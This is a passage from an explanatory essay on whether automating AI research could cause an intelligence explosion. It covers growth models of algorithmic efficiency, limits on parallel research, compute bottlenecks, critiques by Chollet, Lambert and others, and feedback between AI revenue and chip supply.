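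Both calculations assume that training can become as short as its efficiency allows. This assumption may fail, because each training step needs the result of the one before, and adding chips shortens a step only up to a point. Forethought accepts that if the work can't be spread over enough chips, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

Another way to avoid long training runs is to keep improving a model that has already been trained. Developers can train it further on particular skills, give it better instructions, or improve its scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets it use tools and break a task into steps. According to one analysis that Forethought cites, a single improvement of this kind often raises performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally about as much as a hundredfold increase would. If training efficiency doubles every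 4.5 months, a fivefold gain corresponds to more than ten months of progress.

However, these gains apply to particular kinds of task, and a company that relies on them gives up the broader improvement that a new pretrained model would bring. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute again.

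### Is there a shortest possible cycle?

Training runs can keep getting shorter without approaching zero length. If the nth run lasts 1 + 1/n months, the runs take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.33 months and so on, but always more than a month. Forethought argues that runs could eventually approach zero length if each can be somewhat shorter than the last, but that condition isn't enough. Even runs that do approach zero may not shrink fast enough for a singularity, since their total time must also stay finite.

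Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he estimates that the feedback loops in AI development range from decades for designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, to months for designing better pretraining, to seconds for designing better scaffolding. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A system that repeatedly redesigned its own scaffolding might improve for a while, but Ord expects it to run out of gains quickly unless the underlying model changed too. He accepts that companies might shorten every loop by a large factor, but expects each to have a minimum length.

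The minimum length of an improvement cycle is a matter of engineering judgement, and Ord doesn't say what it is. In Eth and Davidson's example, every 30-fold gain in efficiency cuts training time to a third, so four such gains (810,000-fold in all) would shorten a two-month run to about 18 hours. By then, testing a new system or waiting for a person to approve it could easily take longer than training it. A minimum of a few days per cycle would rule out a singularity but still allow around a hundred cycles a year.

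With such a floor, Ord expects an explosion to pass through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the familiar pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work, and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before.
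4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The third phase assumes that each cycle still improves capability by the same percentage, an assumption Ord calls quite plausible but doesn't defend at length. If it holds, a fixed cycle length gives a fixed growth rate. For example, a 10% gain every month multiplies capability by a little over three each year for as long as it lasts. If the percentage gains shrink, the growth rate falls with every cycle, because cycles can no longer get shorter to compensate.

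Suppose the first cycle takes a year and raises capability by 50%. Each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, but never less than a month, and its percentage gain is a fifth smaller.

| Cycle | Length in months | Gain | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 50% | 3% |
| 2 | 6 | 40% | 6% |
| 3 | 3 | 32% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 26% | 16% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
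| 7 | 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 8 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

Each cycle gains less than the last, yet the monthly growth rate rises sixfold over the first five cycles, then falls by half over the next three months. The gains shrink in the same way before and after the fifth cycle, so someone who tracked only the gain per cycle would miss both the acceleration and its end.

Once cycles reach their minimum length, the growth rate can keep rising only if the percentage gain per cycle rises. Faster AI researchers, or more of them, could still raise that gain by doing more work in each cycle, if the extra work more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

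## Can more AI researchers outrun research that keeps getting harder?

Growing difficulty doesn't have to slow AI progress if the number of AI researchers grows even faster. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which a fixed stock of chips at first runs a single AI researcher. The researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes 6 papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

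If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, research still gets harder, but the workforce doubles each time, so the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into eight months. The dividing line between doublings that speed up and doublings that slow down is a factor of two, where the work and the workforce double together and every doubling takes two months.

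### The standard model

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from the central equation of Jones's 1995 growth model. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when software needs half the computing power to reach a given level of performance, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then A rises at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the overall productivity of research. The duplication parameter, λ (lambda), is at most one. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The difficulty parameter, β (beta), is greater than zero, and its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

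growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and the workforce stays the same, every doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 30%. A growing workforce can prevent this slowdown. If it grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually does too, doubling r times for each doubling of the workforce, where r is λ/β. A company that doubles its research staff every year would double its efficiency every ten months if r is 1.2, and every fifteen months if r is 0.8.

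Once AI systems do the research, the workforce no longer depends on hiring. Software that needs half the computing power lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so labour equals chips (C) times efficiency. Ord derives the consequence in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* by putting L = C × A into Jones's equation:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The doubling also makes further research harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. So the growth rate rises exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is greater than one. Growth is then singular as well as super-exponential, because the growth rate in this model is a simple power of A and there is no minimum cycle length.

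The meaning of r varies between papers. Ord uses it for the whole exponent of A in the formula for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, Ord's r is 1.1, while the ratio of λ to β is 1.2. The two numbers are not interchangeable, but both exceed one in exactly the same cases, so the conclusion about acceleration is the same.

In this model, A measures how efficiently a system runs, not how intelligent it is, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

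### One process that accelerates and one that slows

Forethought roughly estimates that efficiency would double every one or two months just after full automation, compared with about every six in early 2025. Suppose the first doubling takes two months. In the model, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, that factor is 0.933, so the doublings get shorter. If λ is 0.4 instead, the factor is 1.072 and they get longer.

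| Doublings completed | Efficiency | Months taken, λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | Months taken, λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 times | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 8 times | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 32 times | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 14.9 | 27.9 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 22.4 | 83.6 |
| 30 | about 1 billion times | 26.1 | 195 |
| infinitely many | no limit | 29.9 | never |

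The two processes end up very differently, but they would be hard to tell apart at first. Their second doublings differ by only eight days, and after three doublings they are less than a month apart. Nobody measures algorithmic efficiency that precisely. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of five to fourteen months. With that much uncertainty, a 7% change from one doubling to the next would be too small to detect.

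Progress can still be fast when r is below one. The process in the right-hand column multiplies efficiency a thousandfold in 28 months. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Efficiency rises about 30-fold within a year before progress slows much further.

r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how strongly. If researchers never duplicated each other's work, λ would be 1, and an r of 1.2 would correspond to a β of 0.83. The infinite series would then end after 18 months instead of 30. For any given r, more duplication makes the acceleration gentler when r is above one, and makes the slowdown gentler when r is below one. Forethought's worked examples ignore duplication, so they exaggerate how quickly the pace changes in both directions.

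Duplication also limits how much progress speeds up when AI systems take over the research. If the workforce suddenly grew a hundredfold, it would work about 16 times as fast with a λ of 0.6, but only about 6 times as fast with a λ of 0.4. How much the workforce would grow is also very uncertain. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, rising to many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to replace human experts might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

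The end date of 30 months depends on each improvement helping with research as soon as it is discovered. If there were a fixed delay, growth would still accelerate, but there would be no singularity. Li and colleagues show that the logarithm of efficiency would eventually be multiplied by r over each delay period, so with an r of 1.2 the logarithm would grow by 20% per period.

Research effort can also grow for reasons outside the loop, and progress can then be very fast even if r is far below one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate that β is 3.1 for technology in the economy as a whole, assuming no duplication, which makes r about 0.3. If research effort grew fivefold every year for a decade, technology would improve about 50-fold, or more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. The threshold at r = 1 determines only whether growth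 can accelerate without such outside help.

### Do extra researchers always help?

The model assumes that λ is the same for a workforce of any size. At λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so they would complete a year's progress in a little over two hours. This is hard to believe if the work includes any experiment that takes longer than that.

The economist Phil Trammell makes this objection precise. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that builds robots. However many of today's engineers joined its staff, they could not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell therefore puts a limit on how much research can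 usefully go on at once:

usable research effort = the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current methods can use at once

Better tools, which Trammell calls parallelization technology, can raise the limit. An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. In AI research, Anthropic's agent teams coordinate many AI agents, which lets a single project use more computing power.

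Whether growth accelerates then depends on how quickly the limit rises. In the accelerating process above, the workforce doubles whenever efficiency doubles. If the limit doubles too, nothing changes. If the limit is already in force and rises by 90% with each doubling of efficiency, growth still accelerates, but the series ends after 53 months instead of 30. If it rises by 78%, the growth rate stays constant. If it rises by 70%, each doubling takes about 3% longer than the last, so growth doesn't become explosive even though λ and β are unchanged and r is still 1.2.

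Trammell sees two main reasons for a limit in AI research. First, some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments but don't shorten each one. Second, researchers have to divide up promising directions, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Copies of one model may divide up directions badly because they tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

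AI researchers also have advantages over people here. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of education, and can read all of their code and experimental records. Trammell expects the move from human to AI researchers to raise the limit a great deal, perhaps in one jump, and thinks further training could eventually make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human teams. But if the workforce keeps growing, a single jump only postpones the problem.

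Nobody has measured how quickly the limit on parallel work rises. Trammell thinks past research usually ran short of researchers before it reached this limit, but its workforce never doubled every few months. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. He mainly objects to forecasts that infer an explosion, and especially its date, from r alone. The limit cannot make growth explosive if r is below one, but if r is above one, we also need to know about the limit to forecast an explosion.

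### Many weak researchers and one strong one

The standard model also adds up all research labour into a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This is questionable even if researchers never get in each other's way. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to a million copies of a mediocre AI system.

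Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do, and holds the numbers of people and chips fixed. AI progress helps research in two ways. Higher efficiency lets the same chips do more work on the tasks that AI can already do. Higher capability, in Tadepalli's sense, increases the share of tasks that AI can do.

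The tasks also depend on one another. A parameter σ (sigma), between zero and one, describes how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. If σ is zero, it can't do so at all, and the scarcest kind of work sets the pace. Tadepalli's baseline is 0.61. If L is the number of human researchers, X is the work of the AI systems measured in human researchers, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do, total research capacity has two ceilings:

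capacity ≤ L + X

capacity ≤ L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

The table applies Tadepalli's formula for research capacity with σ = 0.61. All the numbers are multiples of what the human researchers could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI work equal to 10 human workforces | AI work equal to 1,000 | AI work equal to 1 million | Unlimited AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
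| 90% | 11 | 207 | 363 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | 92,000 | 134,000 |

If AI can do half of the tasks, making it 100,000 times as efficient raises research capacity from 4.3 to only 5.9, because the people doing the other half limit the total. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied how slowly improving activities come to dominate costs. Rising efficiency alone therefore can't keep growth accelerating.

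Capability alone fails for a different reason. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, the same chips have to cover all of them. If AI can do as much work as ten human workforces, raising the share of tasks it can do from 90% to 99% achieves almost nothing, and people and AI together can never do more than 11 times the work of the people alone. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Without those gains, the population is fixed, which in Jones's model rules out even exponential progress.

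A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two conditions. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI technology gives η% (eta) more AI work per chip and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ% (mu). Growth accelerates exactly when both of these hold:

- efficiency improves fast enough: λη > β;
- the human-only share shrinks fast enough: λμ > (1 − σ)β.

If η is one, as in the standard model, the efficiency condition is the familiar r > 1. The new capability condition requires each doubling of AI technology to eliminate at least a fifth of the remaining human-only work if λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.61, or 44% if σ is zero. Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Tadepalli's simulations suggest that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

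*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a model of the wider economy. In that model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. So to argue against an explosion, a sceptic needs to show that the share of tasks AI can't do will stop shrinking or will shrink too slowly, not just that a few such tasks remain.

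Tadepalli's model only partly addresses the complaint about the students, because within a single task a large amount of mediocre work can still replace a small amount of excellent work. If choosing a research direction is one of the tasks, enough poor choosers can equal one good one in the model. The model also treats an AI system with better judgement than any human as merely more efficient, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It assumes people always have some tasks left. If they had none, the human ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain. The model also omits experimental compute, the computing power researchers need to test their ideas.

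### Chollet's case for linear progress

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network library, thinks that exponentially growing effort brings only linear progress. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he notes that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, and that their computers became enormously faster. Yet he judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years. If so much extra effort only kept progress steady, a self-improving AI with a fixed stock of chips should slow down.

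The linear rise in the ratings of chess programs seems to support him. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, points out that computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially over the same 30-plus years.

Chollet also simulated a scientific field with 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each puts the same amount of effort into the remaining discoveries that give the most impact. On average, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet interprets this as an exponential decline and applies it to an AI system that uses its discoveries to speed up its own research. Each discovery adds a fixed fraction less than the one before, so the system's total knowledge approaches a ceiling. Its research speed then levels off while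 its discoveries keep shrinking, so progress slows toward zero.

Chollet's objection implies that β keeps rising as researchers exhaust a field. This is a stronger claim than saying β is large, because no fixed value of β produces a ceiling.

His simulation doesn't show this, however. If contributions kept falling by the same factor as between the first two researchers, the third would contribute 120 points, but in the simulation the third contributes 246. The three simulated contributions are much closer to 801, 332 and 255, which we'd get if total impact grew as the square root of total effort. That is a power law, like those in Jones's model, and it has no ceiling until good discoveries become scarce.

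Under a square-root law, a self-improving AI's progress depends on whether the gains from discoveries add or multiply. If they add, and the system's research effort is proportional to its capability, progress is linear. Chollet reaches this conclusion about science in general, but not about AI. If each point of impact instead raises efficiency by the same percentage, growth accelerates. The tenth doubling of efficiency takes 19 times as much effort as the first, but by then the workforce is 512 times as large. Even with a λ of 0.6, that workforce would do research 42 times as fast as the original one.

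Many improvements to AI software do multiply. A method that halves the cost of training halves whatever cost the earlier methods left. That favours an explosion but doesn't settle the matter, because Chollet chose the distribution of impacts and costs without data, and a different distribution would give a different law. His simulation also has a finite supply of discoveries, so any explosion in it would end. New fields can open up new discoveries, but Chollet argues that founding new fields also gets harder. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a related worry that AI systems trained mainly on human work might remain confined to human concepts.

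The evidence from chess has a simpler problem, which is that it measures progress by ratings. In the standard model, progress feeds back through the amount of research that a stock of chips can do. If a new program needs half the computing power to play at a given level, efficiency has doubled, however few rating points the best program gained. Slowly rising ratings would matter if research depended only on the quality of the best AI researcher and extra copies added nothing, but that would be an objection about λ rather than β.

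Chollet returned to the subject in 2017 with the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes its conclusion that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions limit self-improving systems to linear or S-shaped progress. Chollet treats civilisation as one such system, improving at a roughly linear pace. Crivello replies that civilisation's progress has already become exponential. The disagreement is hard to resolve without an agreed measure of progress.

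MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) challenges the use of human history as a guide. People built up their knowledge of the board game Go over many generations, and even a very talented player who started from nothing could not have matched it. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after three days of playing against itself. So the effort people needed to advance a field may be a poor guide to the effort a machine would need. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a program can check at once whether it has won, and AI research has no comparable score.

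We also can't tell from the record of other sciences where AI research stands now. *From AGI to ASI* expects ideas to get harder to find in AI, as they generally do elsewhere, but considers it possible that automation will raise research output far more than growing difficulty lowers it. It does not predict which effect will come first.

### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI systems are already helping to improve themselves, but expects friction to use up much of the benefit. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that progress over the next few years will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. His premise that an explosion requires each new model to bring a bigger improvement than the last is too strict, because smaller improvements are enough if they arrive quickly enough. His practical objections don't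 depend on that premise.

One objection is that leading models are becoming more complex. Lambert cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The standard model already includes this effect through β, so the brake rules out an explosion only if it is strong enough to make β larger than λ. Lambert doesn't estimate its strength.

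He also thinks that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many goals. In post-training, Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty is in getting the last 1 to 3% of performance. A method that improves one score may make the model worse at something else.

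In Tadepalli's terms, this is a claim that μ is too small, so the human-only share of the work shrinks too slowly. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI systems complete largely on their own has risen quickly, which is evidence against the claim. But AI probably takes over the easiest tasks first. The remaining tasks could include most of the judgement Lambert has in mind, and we can't tell from a few months of figures how quickly AI will take that over.

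Lambert's biggest concern is the number of agents working in parallel. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four AI agents at once. Some researchers can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. He illustrates the problem with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

Here s is the share of the work that must be done in sequence, and n is the number of parallel workers. If s is 10%, ten workers finish about five times as fast as one and a thousand finish 9.9 times as fast, but no number of workers can finish ten times as fast. Tadepalli's human ceiling reduces to the same limit when σ is zero and AI can do 90% of the tasks.

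A constant λ can't represent such a limit, so this objection amounts to Trammell's. AI systems could also assign the tasks, which would remove the limit set by one person's imagination and attention. But Lambert expects the AI systems to run into the same problem soon afterwards, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions. He also expects people to keep deciding which projects receive computing power, although he considers this a minor source of friction.

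Trammell proposes an experiment that could help resolve the disagreement about parallel agents. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. The results would show the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise it. Because every group would start from the same point, the comparison would also help separate duplicated work from the growing difficulty of the research, two effects that are mixed together in the historical record.

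## Can growing compute and reinvested revenue make up for smaller gains?

The standard model of a software intelligence explosion keeps the stock of chips fixed, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Part of this growth would happen regardless of progress in AI research, because chip makers keep improving their products and investors have already paid for new data centres. Better AI adds to the growth by bringing in more money for chips.

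The source of chip growth matters most when r is below one, because software progress on a fixed stock of chips would then fade. Progress continues at a steady pace if the stock of chips grows by a constant percentage each year for reasons unrelated to AI progress, but growth can become explosive if revenue from AI progress funds more chips.

### Chips that multiply whatever the software does

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the stock of chips grows at a constant percentage rate. In the standard model, the growth rate of efficiency (A) is then proportional to C^λ × A^(λ−β), where C is the stock of chips. More chips raise this growth rate and, when r is below one, rising efficiency lowers it. If chips grow at the rate g_C and efficiency at the rate g_A, the two effects cancel when

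λ × g_C = (β − λ) × g_A

Since r is λ/β, this is the same as

g_A = r/(1 − r) × g_C

Efficiency growth settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of chips. It slows when it is above that rate, because research gets harder faster than new chips can compensate, and speeds up when it is below, because the new chips more than compensate. With r at 0.7, efficiency doubles about 2.3 times for every doubling of the chips.

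Adding up the gains from each round gives the same answer. Doubling the chips doubles the workforce, which eventually yields 0.7 doublings of efficiency. That efficiency lets the same chips run more researchers, who yield another 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 doublings, then 0.34, and so on. The efficiency gains sum to 2.3 doublings. When r is one or more, the terms don't shrink, so the sum grows without limit and the formula no longer applies.

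The table uses Epoch AI's 2.6-fold yearly growth in computing capacity.

| r | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of chips | Yearly growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.6-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 9.3-fold |
| 0.8 | 4 | 46-fold |
| 0.9 | 9 | about 5,400-fold |

None of these rows shows explosive growth, because each percentage stays the same from year to year. Some of the rates are still extremely fast, and the last one reflects how the model behaves near r = 1 more than it reflects any plausible future.

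Chip growth also speeds up progress soon after full automation. Without chip growth, the process with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, whose first doubling takes two months, needs 195 months for thirty doublings. If chips grow 2.6-fold a year, it needs 62 months, and its doublings lengthen only slightly, from 2 months to about 2.2.

The steady rate lasts only as long as the growth in chips does. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If r is 0.7 and research is fully automated, a slowdown of that size would cut the steady growth of efficiency from 65-fold a year to 8.5-fold.

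Raw computing power may also be the wrong input to the formula, because the workforce depends on how many AI agents the chips can run. Epoch AI estimates that this number grew 4.6-fold in the year that raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. With 4.6-fold growth as the input, an r of 0.7 would give 35-fold yearly growth in efficiency.

### Do more researchers need more experiments?

AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for their own thinking, because the usual way to find out whether an idea improves a model is to train a model with it. The argument so far assumes they need chips only for thinking. Better software lets a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers, but they may then spend their time waiting to run experiments.

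The queue matters less when researchers can replace experiments with thought. A careful researcher might design a test that needs a tenth of the computing power, or drop a bad idea without testing it. The elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute measures how easily one can replace the other. In Tadepalli's model, σ measures the same thing for different research tasks. The table shows total research effort as labour grows and experimental compute stays fixed, with both weighted equally and everything starting at 1.

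| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no number of AI researchers can do more than double the research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for an explosion on fixed chips. If the elasticity is above one, the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If it is exactly one, only labour's share of the effort feeds back, so with equal weights r must exceed 2. If it is below one, an explosion requires β to be negative, which means ideas get easier to find as the technology advances. They find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

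Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to that change by using much more computing power per employee, then computing power and researchers are easy to substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu found that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, research compute per employee rose by 2.58%. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, well above one, and at that value limited computing power would not stop an explosion.

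The same purchases have another explanation. Leading models grew enormously over the decade, and a test on a small model may not reveal what works on a large one. If experiments have to be close to the size of the leading models, what matters is the number of such experiments a company can afford:

frontier-scale experiments = research compute ÷ training compute

Each operation became cheaper, but each frontier-scale experiment needed so many more operations that its price rose faster than wages. On this reading, companies bought more computing power because each experiment required more of it, not to replace people. The estimated elasticity becomes −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (the theory doesn't allow negative values). If it is zero, adding AI researchers would achieve nothing without more frontier-scale experiments.

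So the answer depends on an assumption about how research works, and the data can't easily test it. Whitfill and Wu tried restricting the sample to one company or to recent years, and measuring prices differently, and describe the results as qualitatively similar. That slightly overstates the similarity for the first model. With a different measure of computing prices, its elasticity falls to 0.89, which is below the threshold of one but too close to be distinguishable from it.

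The figures for research compute are the weakest part of Whitfill and Wu's data. They assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate from Epoch AI, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimated elasticity if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over the decade, both elasticity estimates could be wrong.

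The assumption is a particular problem for the second model, where a constant ratio means that the number of frontier-scale experiments each company could run never changed. Yet the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. If extra people were useless without more experiments, the new hires would have contributed nothing. It seems likelier that the number of useful experiments rose, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong for that reason.

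The effect of outside growth in chips also depends on which of the two models holds. If r is 0.7 and labour easily replaces experiments, efficiency doubles about 2.3 times per doubling of chips. If raw experimental compute limits research effort, extra AI researchers add nothing and the feedback disappears. Efficiency then doubles only 0.7 times per doubling of chips, or roughly once a year at present rates. If experiments must grow in step with training runs, more chips don't allow more experiments unless companies shift chips from training to research, so progress fades even as the number of chips grows.

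### How far small experiments can be trusted

If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed reduction in size like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To escape the compute bottleneck, researchers would have to keep learning how to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve such extrapolation, and they consider the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

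Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason for doubt in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network standard before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

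Gundlach and colleagues then compared the designs at several sizes. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, grew with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to early transformers and another factor of 3.7 to a better balance between model size and training data. Together, these changes make up 88% of the efficiency gain they can reconstruct, measured in doublings. The total gain is a factor of 3,360 at the scale of 2023, but perhaps only 20 for a very small training run.

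Much of what counts as algorithmic progress may therefore come from an old invention whose benefit grows with computing power. Whether there appears to be any progress can even depend on the baseline. One example is a series of increasingly large transformers that all use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each word. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

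This could slow a software intelligence explosion in two ways. If the stock of chips were fixed, old inventions would stop becoming more valuable, so software would improve more slowly than its past record suggests. Researchers might also overlook the best new ideas, because an invention that helps a lot at full scale may help only a little in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

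But their own experiments offer some support for small tests. The largest model in their comparison had only 29 million parameters, and from such models they estimated a 77-fold advantage for transformers at the training scale of 2017. Other researchers had estimated 60-fold, or between 20- and 50-fold. A single small test would have missed most of that gain, but a series at increasing sizes came reasonably close to the other estimates. It is unclear whether this would work for the next invention, since they already knew which one to test. Their study also covers only pretraining and ends in 2023.

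More recent progress seems to have depended less on ever larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If leading models can improve without more training compute, frontier-scale experiments needn't keep using more compute either, which undercuts the pessimistic model. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with his claim about algorithmic progress if most compute goes to experiments, as the estimate for OpenAI suggests.

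The need to run experiments probably slows progress already. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, guesses that AI has made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input alongside experiments, and better algorithms account for only perhaps 60 to 80% of progress. These numbers are one person's judgement.

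### The loop from revenue to chips

The chip stock grows partly because AI models improve. A better model attracts more customers and brings in more revenue, which AI companies spend on more chips. Those chips run more AI researchers, more experiments and larger training runs, which lead to a better model. This loop could in principle run without any new algorithms, if larger training runs alone made the models more valuable.

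Davidson and colleagues give a general condition for growth to become explosive when several such loops operate at once. Each stock that accumulates, such as software or chips, gets a row and a column in a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which additions to the row's stock rise when the column's stock rises by 1%. In this invented example, software and chips each help themselves and each other:

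| | Software rises by 1% | Chips rise by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly additions to software rise by | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Yearly additions to chips rise by | 0.5% | 0.6% |

When chips are fixed, software growth slows. Each 1% rise in the stock of software raises the additions to it by only 0.6%, so the growth rate falls and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. Growth in chips slows in exactly the same way when software is fixed.

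If both stocks rise by 1%, the additions to software rise by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1%, and so do the additions to chips. Because the additions rise by a larger percentage than the stocks, the growth rate increases, and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. The two loops together can therefore sustain an acceleration that neither can sustain alone.

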